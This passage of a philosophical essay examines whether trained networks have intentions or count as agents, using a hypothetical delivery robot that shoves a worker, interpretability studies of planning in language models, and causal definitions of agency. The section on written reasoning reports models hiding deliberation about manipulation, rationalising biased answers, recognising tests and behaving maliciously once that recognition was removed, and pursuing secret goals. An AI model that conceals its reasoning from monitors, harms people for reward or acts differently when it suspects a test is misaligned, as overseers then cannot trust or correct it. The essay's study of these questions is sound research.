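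Habits raise the same difficulty. The cyclist who forgets the bookshop makes every turn on the way home without thinking. We can call the turns intentional because he intends to get home, but riding past the shop wasn't part of his plan. Animals are harder to classify. A cat that stalks a bird changes course as the bird moves and gives up when it flies away, so something guides the cat towards the bird. But this doesn't show that the cat decided on the hunt beforehand or would pass up other opportunities to continue it. On the planning theory, an animal or a network can act with a purpose without having an intention.

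### Whether picking the best-scoring option involves commitment

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use the planning theory to question whether chatbots intend anything. An agent that forms an intention commits itself to certain actions and outcomes. It then generally considers only compatible options, so it may miss a better one. Developers train a chatbot to produce text that scores well on a reward model, a program that estimates which replies human raters would prefer. Stone and Stojnić see no clear reason why choosing the best-scoring option should involve commitment to any outcome. A high score also doesn't have to depend on what a reply means, since a reward model could give higher scores to the word "yes" whatever claim came after it.

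They conclude only that chatbots may well lack ordinary intentions. They deny that a sentence needs an intention behind it to be meaningful, so their main thesis, that a chatbot's sentences have their usual meanings, doesn't depend on whether chatbots have intentions.

The delivery robot can show when commitment leads to different behaviour from choosing the best-scoring option. Suppose the robot has taken k steps along the long route when it sees somebody open the door on the short route and hold it open. If it carries on, its return is 0.20. If it turns back, it needs another k steps to reach the start and then 8 more, so its return is 1 − 0.05(2k + 8). Suppose also that working out whether to turn back takes as long as three steps and so lowers the return by 0.15.

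| Steps taken when the door opens | Return from turning back | Gain over carrying on | Is the gain worth 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | No |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | No |

After three steps, the robot would change its plan if it reconsidered, but it would gain less from the change than it would lose by thinking. Bratman holds that it can be reasonable to stick to the original plan in cases like this. An agent can't regularly calculate whether to reconsider, so it has to rely on habits, which Bratman judges by how well they serve the agent in the long run. A system that could compare the routes instantly at every step would turn back and earn 0.30.

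Persistence is weak evidence of commitment. After five steps, turning back would earn the robot only 0.10, so even a system with no commitments would carry on. We learn something only if the robot keeps to its route when a better one is available, and even then it may not have noticed the open door.

Stone and Stojnić's argument has a gap, because the trained network need not use the score to make its choices. The robot's network, for example, never receives the return. Training for high scores could also favour commitment. If thinking takes three steps, a robot that carries on after the third step scores 0.20, while one that stops, thinks and turns back scores 0.15, so training would make carrying on more common. This depends on whether reconsidering takes the network extra time or computation. A simple network does the same amount of calculation at every step, so it saves nothing by keeping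 to an earlier choice. A language model that reasons in writing takes longer with every word, so it could benefit from settling a question and moving on.

Stone and Stojnić consider newer systems that write out their reasoning or gather documents before they answer. They reply that these additions constrain the system's choices but leave the same reward model guiding them. They dismiss the additions too quickly, because constraining later choices is one of the roles of an intention. If a model writes that it will take the long route and then stops considering the short one, the written sentence fills that role. To fill the others, it would also have to lead the model to work out the means, guide its actions and persist through small changes in circumstances.

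Their doubts are more convincing about the guessing game, where the chatbot's object could change each time its answer was regenerated, so it had not settled on one. Neither a high score nor a claim to have decided is evidence of commitment, though a network that earns high scores may still have commitments.

### Whether a plan has to be explicit

Bratman's theory does not require a plan to resemble a written list. Plans usually start out sketchy, and people mostly keep to them out of habit. Millgram (2026) explains in *The Intention of Intention* that philosophers who regard intentions as mental states would now identify them by their functional role, meaning how they interact with other states, perception and behaviour. A pattern of activity inside a network could therefore count as an intention if it had the right functional role, even if nobody could read it as a sentence.

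An explicit sequence of future actions may not be an intention. The full AlphaGo program looks ahead through possible moves, but it searches again before each of its turns and can abandon the line of play it favoured on its previous turn. Bridewell goes further, saying that nothing in AlphaGo's structure corresponds to intentions, beliefs or desires.

If playing the roles is enough, intentions may seem too easy to have, since a programmer could write a rule for dropping goals in a few lines. Bridewell objects that a logic can capture some features of intention and leave out others that people rely on. When we know someone's plan, for example, we can predict which objects and events will matter to them, and this may not hold for a program built on such a logic. He would also expect a robot that can't open a door to look for another way to reach its goal, by learning a skill, making a tool,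 asking for help or forming a new plan.

The best response is to require all the roles together, in a variety of situations. One lapse would not disqualify a system, since people also make inconsistent plans and forget to work out how to carry them out. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bratman's later essays describes his requirements as demands of rationality, which people can fail to meet by reasoning badly.

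Some philosophers would not look for a separate state. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* is the subject of Millgram's essay, denied that an intention is something added to an action. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, which sends poisoned water to a house and kills the people inside. He acts intentionally because he understands each of these things as a way of doing the next, and he can say so if asked why he is moving his arm. Millgram finds her argument against a separate state unconvincing by itself, because such a state could direct the action rather than just label it. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, also wants to give intentions a smaller part in the theory of rationality and actions a larger one.

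If Anscombe is right, the lack of a separate plan inside the robot proves less than Bratman's theory suggests. But her account would not make it easy to ascribe an intention to the robot either. The robot would have to understand shoving the worker as a way of opening the door, and network B's rule requires no such understanding.

### The two networks and their missing plans

Networks A and B choose each action from what they currently observe. Nobody has shown that either contains a state that plays the roles of an intention, and their behaviour gives little reason to expect one. If the worker steps back onto the sensor after the first shove and the door shuts again, both networks shove the worker again because the same conditions have triggered the same rule. An observer could mistake this for an agent checking whether it succeeded and trying again.

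We could test the two networks better by jamming the sensor, so that the door stays shut after the worker has gone. An agent that intended to open the door would still need to find a way to do so, but neither network's rule gives it anything more to do about the door. The earlier tests also suggest that B does not intend to open the door. It does not push a box off the sensor, so it fails to look for other means, and it shoves the worker even when the door is barred, where an agent should have dropped the plan as hopeless. We could also check whether choosing a route rules out other options, for instance by offering the robot a second errand on the long route after it has set off on the short one.

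On the planning theory, we should not say that either network directly intended the shove unless somebody finds a plan, perhaps by examining the network's internal activity. We should not say that it obliquely intended the crate to fall either. Bratman traces the distinction between direct and oblique intention to Jeremy Bentham, and takes it to suggest that an agent can bring about a result intentionally by intending something else that it expects to cause the result. If the network intended nothing, the fall cannot be a side effect of an intended act, even if the network foresaw it.

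The theory is harder to apply to a network that behaves exactly as the delivery profile predicts but compares all its options afresh at every step, so that it never settles on a plan in advance. We would hardly excuse a person for shoving someone out of the way just because they had decided to do it only a moment before. The law doesn't require advance planning either. Bridewell notes that it recognises crimes of passion, whose outcomes people intend only in the moment.

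Bratman can allow for this because he accepts that people have intentions about what they are doing now. But he explains these present intentions by starting with intentions about the future, and he expects present intentions to constrain the agent's other intentions in the same way. A network that settles nothing in advance may have no other intentions to constrain. If it represents the open door as the result of the shove, and shoves for that reason, it is acting in order to open the door. That is enough for direct intention in the ordinary sense, even if Bratman's theory would require more.

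## Looking for plans inside trained networks

We may never be able to tell from the robot's behaviour whether its network shoves the worker in order to open the door, but the inside of a trained network is unusually easy to examine. The network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the network can record and overwrite. Researchers can therefore look for activations that carry information about something the network has yet to do, change them while it runs, and see whether it then behaves as if its plan had changed.

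### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually search for plans with probes, like the ones Arghal and colleagues trained on their maze model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this evidence merely correlational, since the network may not use what the probe reads. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but counting in twos requires no planning.

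Network A would mislead an investigator in the same way. Whenever a worker stood at the door in training, A shoved and the door opened, so any activation that registers the worker also predicts an open door. A probe could therefore detect "open door" inside a network that only reacts to workers.

Changing the activations is a better test. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it must have been using that information. But a state can affect the output without being a plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California,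 it answered Sacramento. The model was working out an answer in two steps, but it wasn't doing anything for the sake of something later.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write earlier words that suit it, which they call backward planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, use the same two terms and add that backward planning succeeds only if the earlier words make the later one more likely. Suppose researchers change the planned word to w. If c is what the model would have written before the change and c′ is what it writes after it, success means that

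P(w | c′) > P(w | c)

Backward planning matters more for intention because it resembles choosing a means to an end. For the robot to plan backward, its internal representation of the open door would have to produce the shove as well as the drive through the doorway.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how it produced the rhyme, they trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of the first. The second network had 30 million features, units that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning, such as a word or a sound. Tracing back from "rabbit", they found that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before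 the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

They then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, which made other rhymes, such as "habit", much more common. The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", which Maar and colleagues quote. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed both rhymes and added a feature for "green" from another poem, which could make the model end the line on "green" even though it doesn't rhyme. The same change at any other position in the text had no effect.

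This meets both conditions, but only in selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, and they can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their tool missed it. Their methods gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't repeat the work because the model is proprietary.

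Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 models that anyone can download, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They chose ten families of rhyming words and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for instance, they averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with each word. They then added the difference, multiplied by 1.5, to the activations h for a new line that rhymes with "sick":

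h → h + 1.5 (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

Except in the models that rhymed worst, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the correct one appeared without steering. The rest of the line often changed too. Google's Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the rest of the line helped produce the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, though nothing in the prompt still called for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism in language models.

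Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give reason to doubt that. They tested 14 models from three families by copying activations from one run into another. In one example, they copied activations from a run whose first line ended in "fear" into a run whose first line ended in "fright". If the copied activations determine the rhyme, the second line should switch to rhyming with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied activations at every layer, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it.

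| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the largest models of all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from what was stored at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. The other models used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme, so they hadn't planned it in advance.

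This weakens the result from the 23 models. Steering at the last word worked in all of them, but typically in the lower layers, where the activations probably still encode little more than the word itself. Changing them comes close to changing the prompt. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's findings. In Gemma3 27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Copying the contributions of those five alone switched the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for copying everything at the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts.

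Hanna and Ameisen found even less planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not lead to it any better than the original words did. The models usually detected that the line was about to end and only then retrieved the sound they needed from the earlier text.

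The two tests of wording may not conflict. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the pressure to rhyme could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. In Maar and colleagues' test, only those words could produce the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen did see signs of preparation over a few words, such as a feature for "night" that was active before a model wrote "in the night".

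Their clearest evidence of backward planning covers only two words. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made it much more likely. Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that answer to select the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

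### Plans in games

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines DRC, a network that learned to play Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in planner. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The researchers used probes to find concepts that a planner would need, then followed how plans formed out of them. The plans predicted the long-term effects of actions and influenced which ones the network chose. When the researchers altered the plans, the network's behaviour changed. The plans appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to play better when given extra computation.

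The learned method looked much like a search from both ends, in which a planner works forward from the current position and backward from the goal until the two paths meet. Jenner and colleagues had already found learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network, in a 2024 study that Ma and Rui cite.

The Sokoban result shows that reward-based training can produce a plan even if nobody writes a planner. That doesn't mean training on the robot's task would produce one. Sokoban players do badly if they don't look ahead, but at the robot's door the rule "shove if there is a worker" already earned the highest return that training offered. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models, too, may learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing their errors. In ordinary language-model training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next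 word, so failing to prepare adds little to its error. Training may favor planning more when a network has to continue from its own mistakes. We should therefore expect plans when rewards depend on several steps fitting together, and an investigator could check whether the robot's training included any such tasks.

### Five properties of an intention

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an argument by the philosopher Iwan Williams, who compares findings like these with what philosophers expect of an intention. He considers two kinds of representation, output features and function vectors. Output features directly raise or lower the probability of particular words, as in the couplet experiments. Function vectors represent a task, such as giving a word's opposite. When a prompt includes a few examples of the task, certain attention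 heads respond in a similar way each time. Researchers average each head's response and add the averages, and the resulting vector can make the model perform the task.

Williams draws his five properties largely from Bratman's account of what intentions do:

| Property | What it requires | Do the representations have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's function is to make the world match its content | Plausibly, in some models |
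| Temporal distality | It can concern outcomes that are some way off | Yes, at least ten tokens (words or parts of words) ahead |
| Abstraction | More than one outcome can satisfy it | Yes |
| Commitment | It coheres with other intentions, is fairly stable and ends deliberation | Doubtful |
| Planning | It is a core part of a wider system of plans | Only in part |

In the abstract on his PhilPeople page, Iwan Williams writes that the representations resemble intentions in many respects, perhaps surprisingly many, but differ from human intentions in important ways.

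His doubts about commitment come from how models handle alternatives. A model that seems to have settled on ending a line with "hat" may still write words that would suit "cat", so the word it didn't choose continues to influence the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people, too, often keep a Plan B in mind and carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open.

The reply shows that a committed agent can still pay attention to alternatives, but not that the model is committed. Someone with a Plan B has settled on Plan A and needs a reason to switch. Researchers could test the model by making "cat" a slightly better ending halfway through the line. If the model switched whenever another ending became slightly better, it would resemble the robot that compares its routes again at every step.

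Stability is also weak evidence here. These language models are transformers, networks in which activations at earlier positions don't change as the text grows. A rhyme represented at the line break therefore stays there until the end of the line, whether or not anything in the model resists reconsidering it.

### Whether internal evidence can stand alone

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask more generally whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split this into whether models represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They take five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that a model's internal states carry information about the world, affect what the model does, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning,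 mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a selective process. One of their examples is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models clearly represent the world, but they do not conclude that the models have intentions. For them, the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals explain them best. They consider models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

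Friedman and Duede think this kind of research starts in the wrong place. What researchers find inside a network depends partly on the concepts they bring. In the Othello work, classifying features as "black" and "white" gave very different results from classifying them as "my turn" and "your turn". Probes are also too coarse to distinguish some mental states. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance may guide her actions just as a belief would, but it varies with what is at stake, while a belief should respond to evidence. We can tell acceptance from belief only by watching her in different circumstances.

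Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on electric fish, which change their electric fields to avoid jamming one another. Scientists first studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They later watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produces much narrower signals. Testing those revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and how much of the conversation the model retains.

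An investigator's label for a feature can be wrong. A feature labelled "the door will open" might actually mean "nobody will be on the sensor", because the two always occurred together in training. An investigator can separate the two by jamming the sensor. The risk of mislabelling is some reason to rank internal evidence below behavioural evidence, but not a strong one, because an intervention experiment also ends with a measurement of behaviour, such as which word the model wrote. Internal evidence can also help explain a single event, which behavioural profiles do poorly. If the robot kept a record of what its sensors detected, investigators could run the same frozen network on that record, alter the suspected plan, and see whether the network still produces the shove.

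### What written reasoning reveals

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they act, so it may seem possible to find their plans without searching inside the network. Suppose such a model steers the robot and writes that it will move the worker so that the door opens. That sentence may well be guiding the robot, because a language model reads its own earlier words and they affect what comes next. Investigators can test this without examining the network's internals by replacing the sentence with one that chooses the long route and letting the model continue. If the robot still shoves the worker, the written plan was not controlling it.

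Written reasoning can also come after the decision it appears to explain. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and others biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations rationalising those answers. Newer reasoning models do the same, they add, citing Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Maar and colleagues regard this as a form of implicit planning, because the model already has an answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, much as Claude wrote a line that led to "rabbit". The explanation is then poor evidence of why the model chose the answer. An investigator could look for this by changing something that the reasoning never mentions and checking whether the decision changes. If the robot shoves only when its instructions threaten a penalty for lateness, but always writes that it is clearing the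 doorway for safety, safety is probably not its reason.

Models can also leave a plan out of what they write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2026, describes a way to look for this unspoken reasoning. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated which changes in the activations make the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They could then list the words that the current activations favour, whether or not the model ever writes them. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers, but the list also included "halfway" and "done".

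In safety tests, the lists revealed deliberation about leverage and manipulation that was not explicit in what the model wrote. "Secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code. Sometimes the words "fake" or "fictional" suggested that a model had recognised a test, and removing the representations of these words could bring out malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. A harmless written plan is therefore weak evidence that a model has no harmful one. However, the lists only cover concepts that fit into a single token, and a word on its own is ambiguous. "Trick" might appear because a model is planning to deceive someone or because it has noticed someone trying to deceive it.

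The same research gives some reason to take written reasoning seriously. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so a complicated plan probably depends on states that the model could put into words. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they hadn't trained directly. Some of the same states therefore seem to affect both what a model is ready to say and what it does.

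The difficulty of the task also affects whether a model's written reasoning is part of its plan. Maar and colleagues quote an argument by Kambhampati and others that a system that spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. The rhyme experiments suggest that a model can still make a short plan in that time. A long plan is more likely to need the written text as working space. If a model fails at a task without writing but succeeds with it, and editing the text changes what the model does, the text is probably part of the plan that guides its actions. Hanna and Ameisen mention 2025 work by Meinke and others, who induced models to pursue secret goals and detected this by reading their reasoning. Relying on a sentence of explanation would be riskier when the model could have chosen the action that follows without it, such as a two-step shove.

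### How far a positive finding reaches

When an experiment meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, we can say that the network represented a later output and that this representation shaped the earlier outputs to fit it. In the language models, the later output was at most a line of verse away, and in Sokoban, the plan was for solving a puzzle. A person who intends to keep workers safe, or to get rid of them, carries that aim from one job to the next. None of the experiments on rhymes and games tested for an aim that lasts across tasks.

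Planning in language models also appears to be fragmented. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry a rhyme through a couplet contribute little when the same model plans an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen also describe piecemeal abilities rather than one mechanism that serves every task. A frozen network doesn't normally keep its activations from one task to the next, so a standing commitment would have to come from its parameters, its instructions or notes that it saves. The model that tended to write malicious code comes closer to having one, since training had built a lasting tendency into its parameters. But a model can have a recurring tendency without having settled on anything, as with network A's tendency to shove workers.

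An unsuccessful search is even harder to interpret, because the tools miss a lot. If investigators find no plan in the robot, they should say which representations they looked for and whether the same methods have found plans in similar networks.

The robot doesn't need a lasting aim to intend this shove, which takes only two steps and opens the door at once. Suppose investigators find a state that represents what the door will do after the shove, and when they change it from "opens" to "stays shut", the robot takes the long route. That would be good evidence that it shoves workers because it expects this to open the door, and so directly intends the shove in the ordinary sense. They would need further tests to learn whether it would also shove a worker who blocked its way somewhere else.

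## Deciding whether the network or its training is the agent

Suppose investigators search the robot's network and find no state that represents what the door will do. The shove still wouldn't be a coincidence, because shoving opens the door and training made shoving common through the returns that followed. Perhaps the network and its training process together acted in order to open the door, rather than the network alone. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Discovering Agents*, using a general definition of an agent.

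### Agents as systems that adapt

On one definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

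The definition therefore depends on what a system would do in other circumstances. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's comparison of agents and devices considers only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent. They add that a goal can't shorten the description of a system that only ever chooses between two options, because that description is already very short.

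They make "would adapt" precise with a *causal model*, a graph of variables with rules for how each depends on others. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, or changes its rule, to see what else changes. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), and that affects whether it gets some cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

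Ordinary variables such as D, X and U take a value each time the mouse runs. Kenton and colleagues give each one a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that ordinary variable depends on the variables that affect it. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for U is the location of the cheese, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy. Causal modellers commonly assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. An agent breaks this assumption because its policy responds to changes in the mechanisms that determine what its actions achieve.

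If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds the other 30% of the time. If somebody moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two success rates swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It would also go left if the ice instead became so slippery that p fell to 0.25.

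The mouse can adapt only if it has some way of finding out that the cheese has moved. If we move the cheese on a single run, after the mouse has settled on going right, it will go right and probably miss the cheese. This is a post-policy intervention, which comes too late to change the policy. If we move the cheese for every run, the mouse can learn from repeated trials and settle on a different policy. This is a pre-policy intervention, and only interventions of this kind test whether a system adapts.

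The policy must also change because of what the actions bring about. Kenton and colleagues test this by cutting the link between an action and its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, it should stop responding to where the cheese is placed. If its position no longer affected whether it got any cheese, it should stop responding to the ice, because it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Being an agent in this sense doesn't determine which results the agent intends. Ward and others give a separate causal definition of intention.

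### The thermostat and the frozen policy

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

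They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produced the robot's network. Most networks trained this way would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but say that the learned policy in general is not one, because it is frozen and won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

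We can apply this to the robot by changing what a shove achieves. Somebody could hold the door open, so that shoving only wastes two steps. Or we could jam the sensor, so that the door stays shut after the worker has gone and the robot fails after 20 steps.

| Change | Network A, frozen | Network B, frozen | After enough retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody holds the door open | Shoves, 0.50 | Drives through, 0.60 | Drives through, 0.60 |
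| The sensor jams | Shoves, −1.00 | Shoves, −1.00 | Takes the long route, 0.20 |

When the door is held open, the frozen network A still shoves the worker. If we retrain A with the door open, it stops shoving because 0.60 is higher than 0.50. Network B drives through without retraining because its rule was always to shove only at a shut door, and its camera shows an open one. This isn't adaptation in the relevant sense. When the sensor jams, the camera shows nothing unusual, and B shoves as uselessly as A.

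Retraining may take a while to work. An untrained network that tries driving through, shoving and the long route equally often has an average return of 0.43. Shoving earns more than that, so it becomes more common at first and declines only after the average passes 0.50. If we start from network A, which almost always shoves, training can reward driving straight through only when A happens to try it. Kenton and colleagues' proofs apply to agents that always find the best policy, and real training only approximates this. If the network still shoves after a short period of retraining, that is weak evidence that the training process doesn't adapt.

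Many training methods also use two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts returns. Kenton and colleagues' procedure classifies these as two agents, since the actor optimises the critic's scores and the critic optimises the accuracy of its predictions. If the sensor jammed while we held the critic's scores fixed, the actor would keep shoving. If the critic could learn, its score for shoving would fall from 0.50 towards −1.00 and the actor would switch to the long route. Modelling the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. A coarser model that treats the pair as one agent avoids this mistake, so "the training process" can be a reasonable name for a system containing several agents.

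An analysis that leaves out how a system was created can miss what the system influences. Everitt and others had proposed training a content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than on real clicks, to remove any incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such a model from past data about users. A change in how people respond to recommendations would then change the predicted clicks, which would in turn change the recommender's policy. On that reading, the recommender influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although a graph without the mechanisms would not show it.

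### Frozen networks that still adapt

Kenton and colleagues say only that a frozen policy *in general* isn't an agent, and language models may be exceptions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues observe in *Agency from a causal perspective* that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt. They describe adaptation as a matter of degree and borrow Dennett's distinction between systems that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last and highest group.

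Suppose a language model steers the robot, and someone tells it in its instructions that the sensor is broken and the door will stay shut. If the model then takes the long route, it has responded to a change in what a shove achieves, without any change to its parameters. Network A couldn't do this because it has no input through which anyone could tell it about the sensor.

A defender of the original verdict might reply that the model's policy is still the same, since the same parameters would always produce the same response to the same text. We can write the policy as

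π(a | s, c)

where s is what the robot observes at the moment and c is everything it has read or remembers from before. The rule that turns s and c together into an action never changes in a frozen network. But each value of c also gives a rule for turning s into an action, and that rule changes when somebody mentions the broken sensor. Whether the model adapts its policy depends on which of these rules we call the policy.

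One of Kenton and colleagues' own examples favours the rule that changes with c. They describe a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each choice depends on what the program chose and received in the previous round. When they combine the rounds into a single graph, the payoffs influence the policy and the program's choice counts as a decision. Yet the program can run the same code throughout, just as a frozen network keeps the same parameters, so being frozen doesn't by itself prevent a system from being an agent. Network A doesn't qualify as an agent because nothing it learns about its shoves can affect what it does next.

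Investigators could test a frozen network with a memory by having it make ten deliveries in a row with the sensor jammed. A robot that never adapts would earn −1.00 each time, or −10 in total. One that shoves on the first delivery and then takes the long route nine times would earn −1.00 + 9 × 0.20 = 0.80. The investigators could then repair the sensor, tell the robot, and see whether it starts shoving again.

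Passing this one test would not show much, because training might have added a rule such as "take the long route if the last shove failed". The investigators should try other changes too, such as a door that opens when someone presses a button. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, for a class of decision problems, a system that adapts well to enough changes must have learned a causal model.

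The maze experiments give some evidence from a real system. When the researchers removed the locked door, the language model usually ignored the key, although its parameters had not changed. But the model could see from the grid that there was no door, so it may have been following a fixed rule about what it saw, as network B does at an open door. A stronger test would leave the door in the grid and tell the model that it opens without a key.

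The original definition also does not specify what a system has to know about the change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a version in which agents would adapt if they were *aware* that their decisions influenced the world differently. This "functional agency" requires, among other things, the ability to represent how actions relate to outcomes. The simplest training method may not meet that condition, since it only makes well-rewarded behaviour more probable and contains no model of what a shove does to a door. A frozen language model that can predict the effects of a shove might then qualify as an agent even though the process that trained it does not.

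Language models also complicate the distinction between interventions before and after a policy is settled. In a LessWrong critique of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that agents capable of reflection can switch policy in response to a single event. A robot that reasons in writing might learn about the broken sensor halfway through a delivery and immediately change its behavior. Investigators need to know when such a system got the information, as well as whether its parameters could change.

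### How far back the agent extends

If we count the process that created a system as part of the agent, we need a reason to stop there. Engineers wrote the training program and would have written a different one for a different kind of robot. A firm hired the engineers and would have hired others for a different product. Evolution shaped the people who run the firm. Each larger system would also have turned out differently if its actions had different effects.

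Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that people who had evolved under other conditions would have other reflexes, so he traces a reflex back to a decision by evolution. He said a thermostat similarly inherits its agency from its designers. He suggested distinguishing these cases from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt called these thoughts half-developed.

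Kenton and colleagues' procedure also does not settle whether the network or its training is the agent. In one of their examples, a blueprint determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct. If we include all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings, the blueprint is still the decision, but the goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer. They regard all three descriptions as reasonable and accept that what counts as a decision depends on the variables in the model. Their procedure also merges agents that share a goal. It assigned all the decisions of a person and a robot with the same goal to one agent, and it might do the same to a training program and the engineers who want what it rewards.

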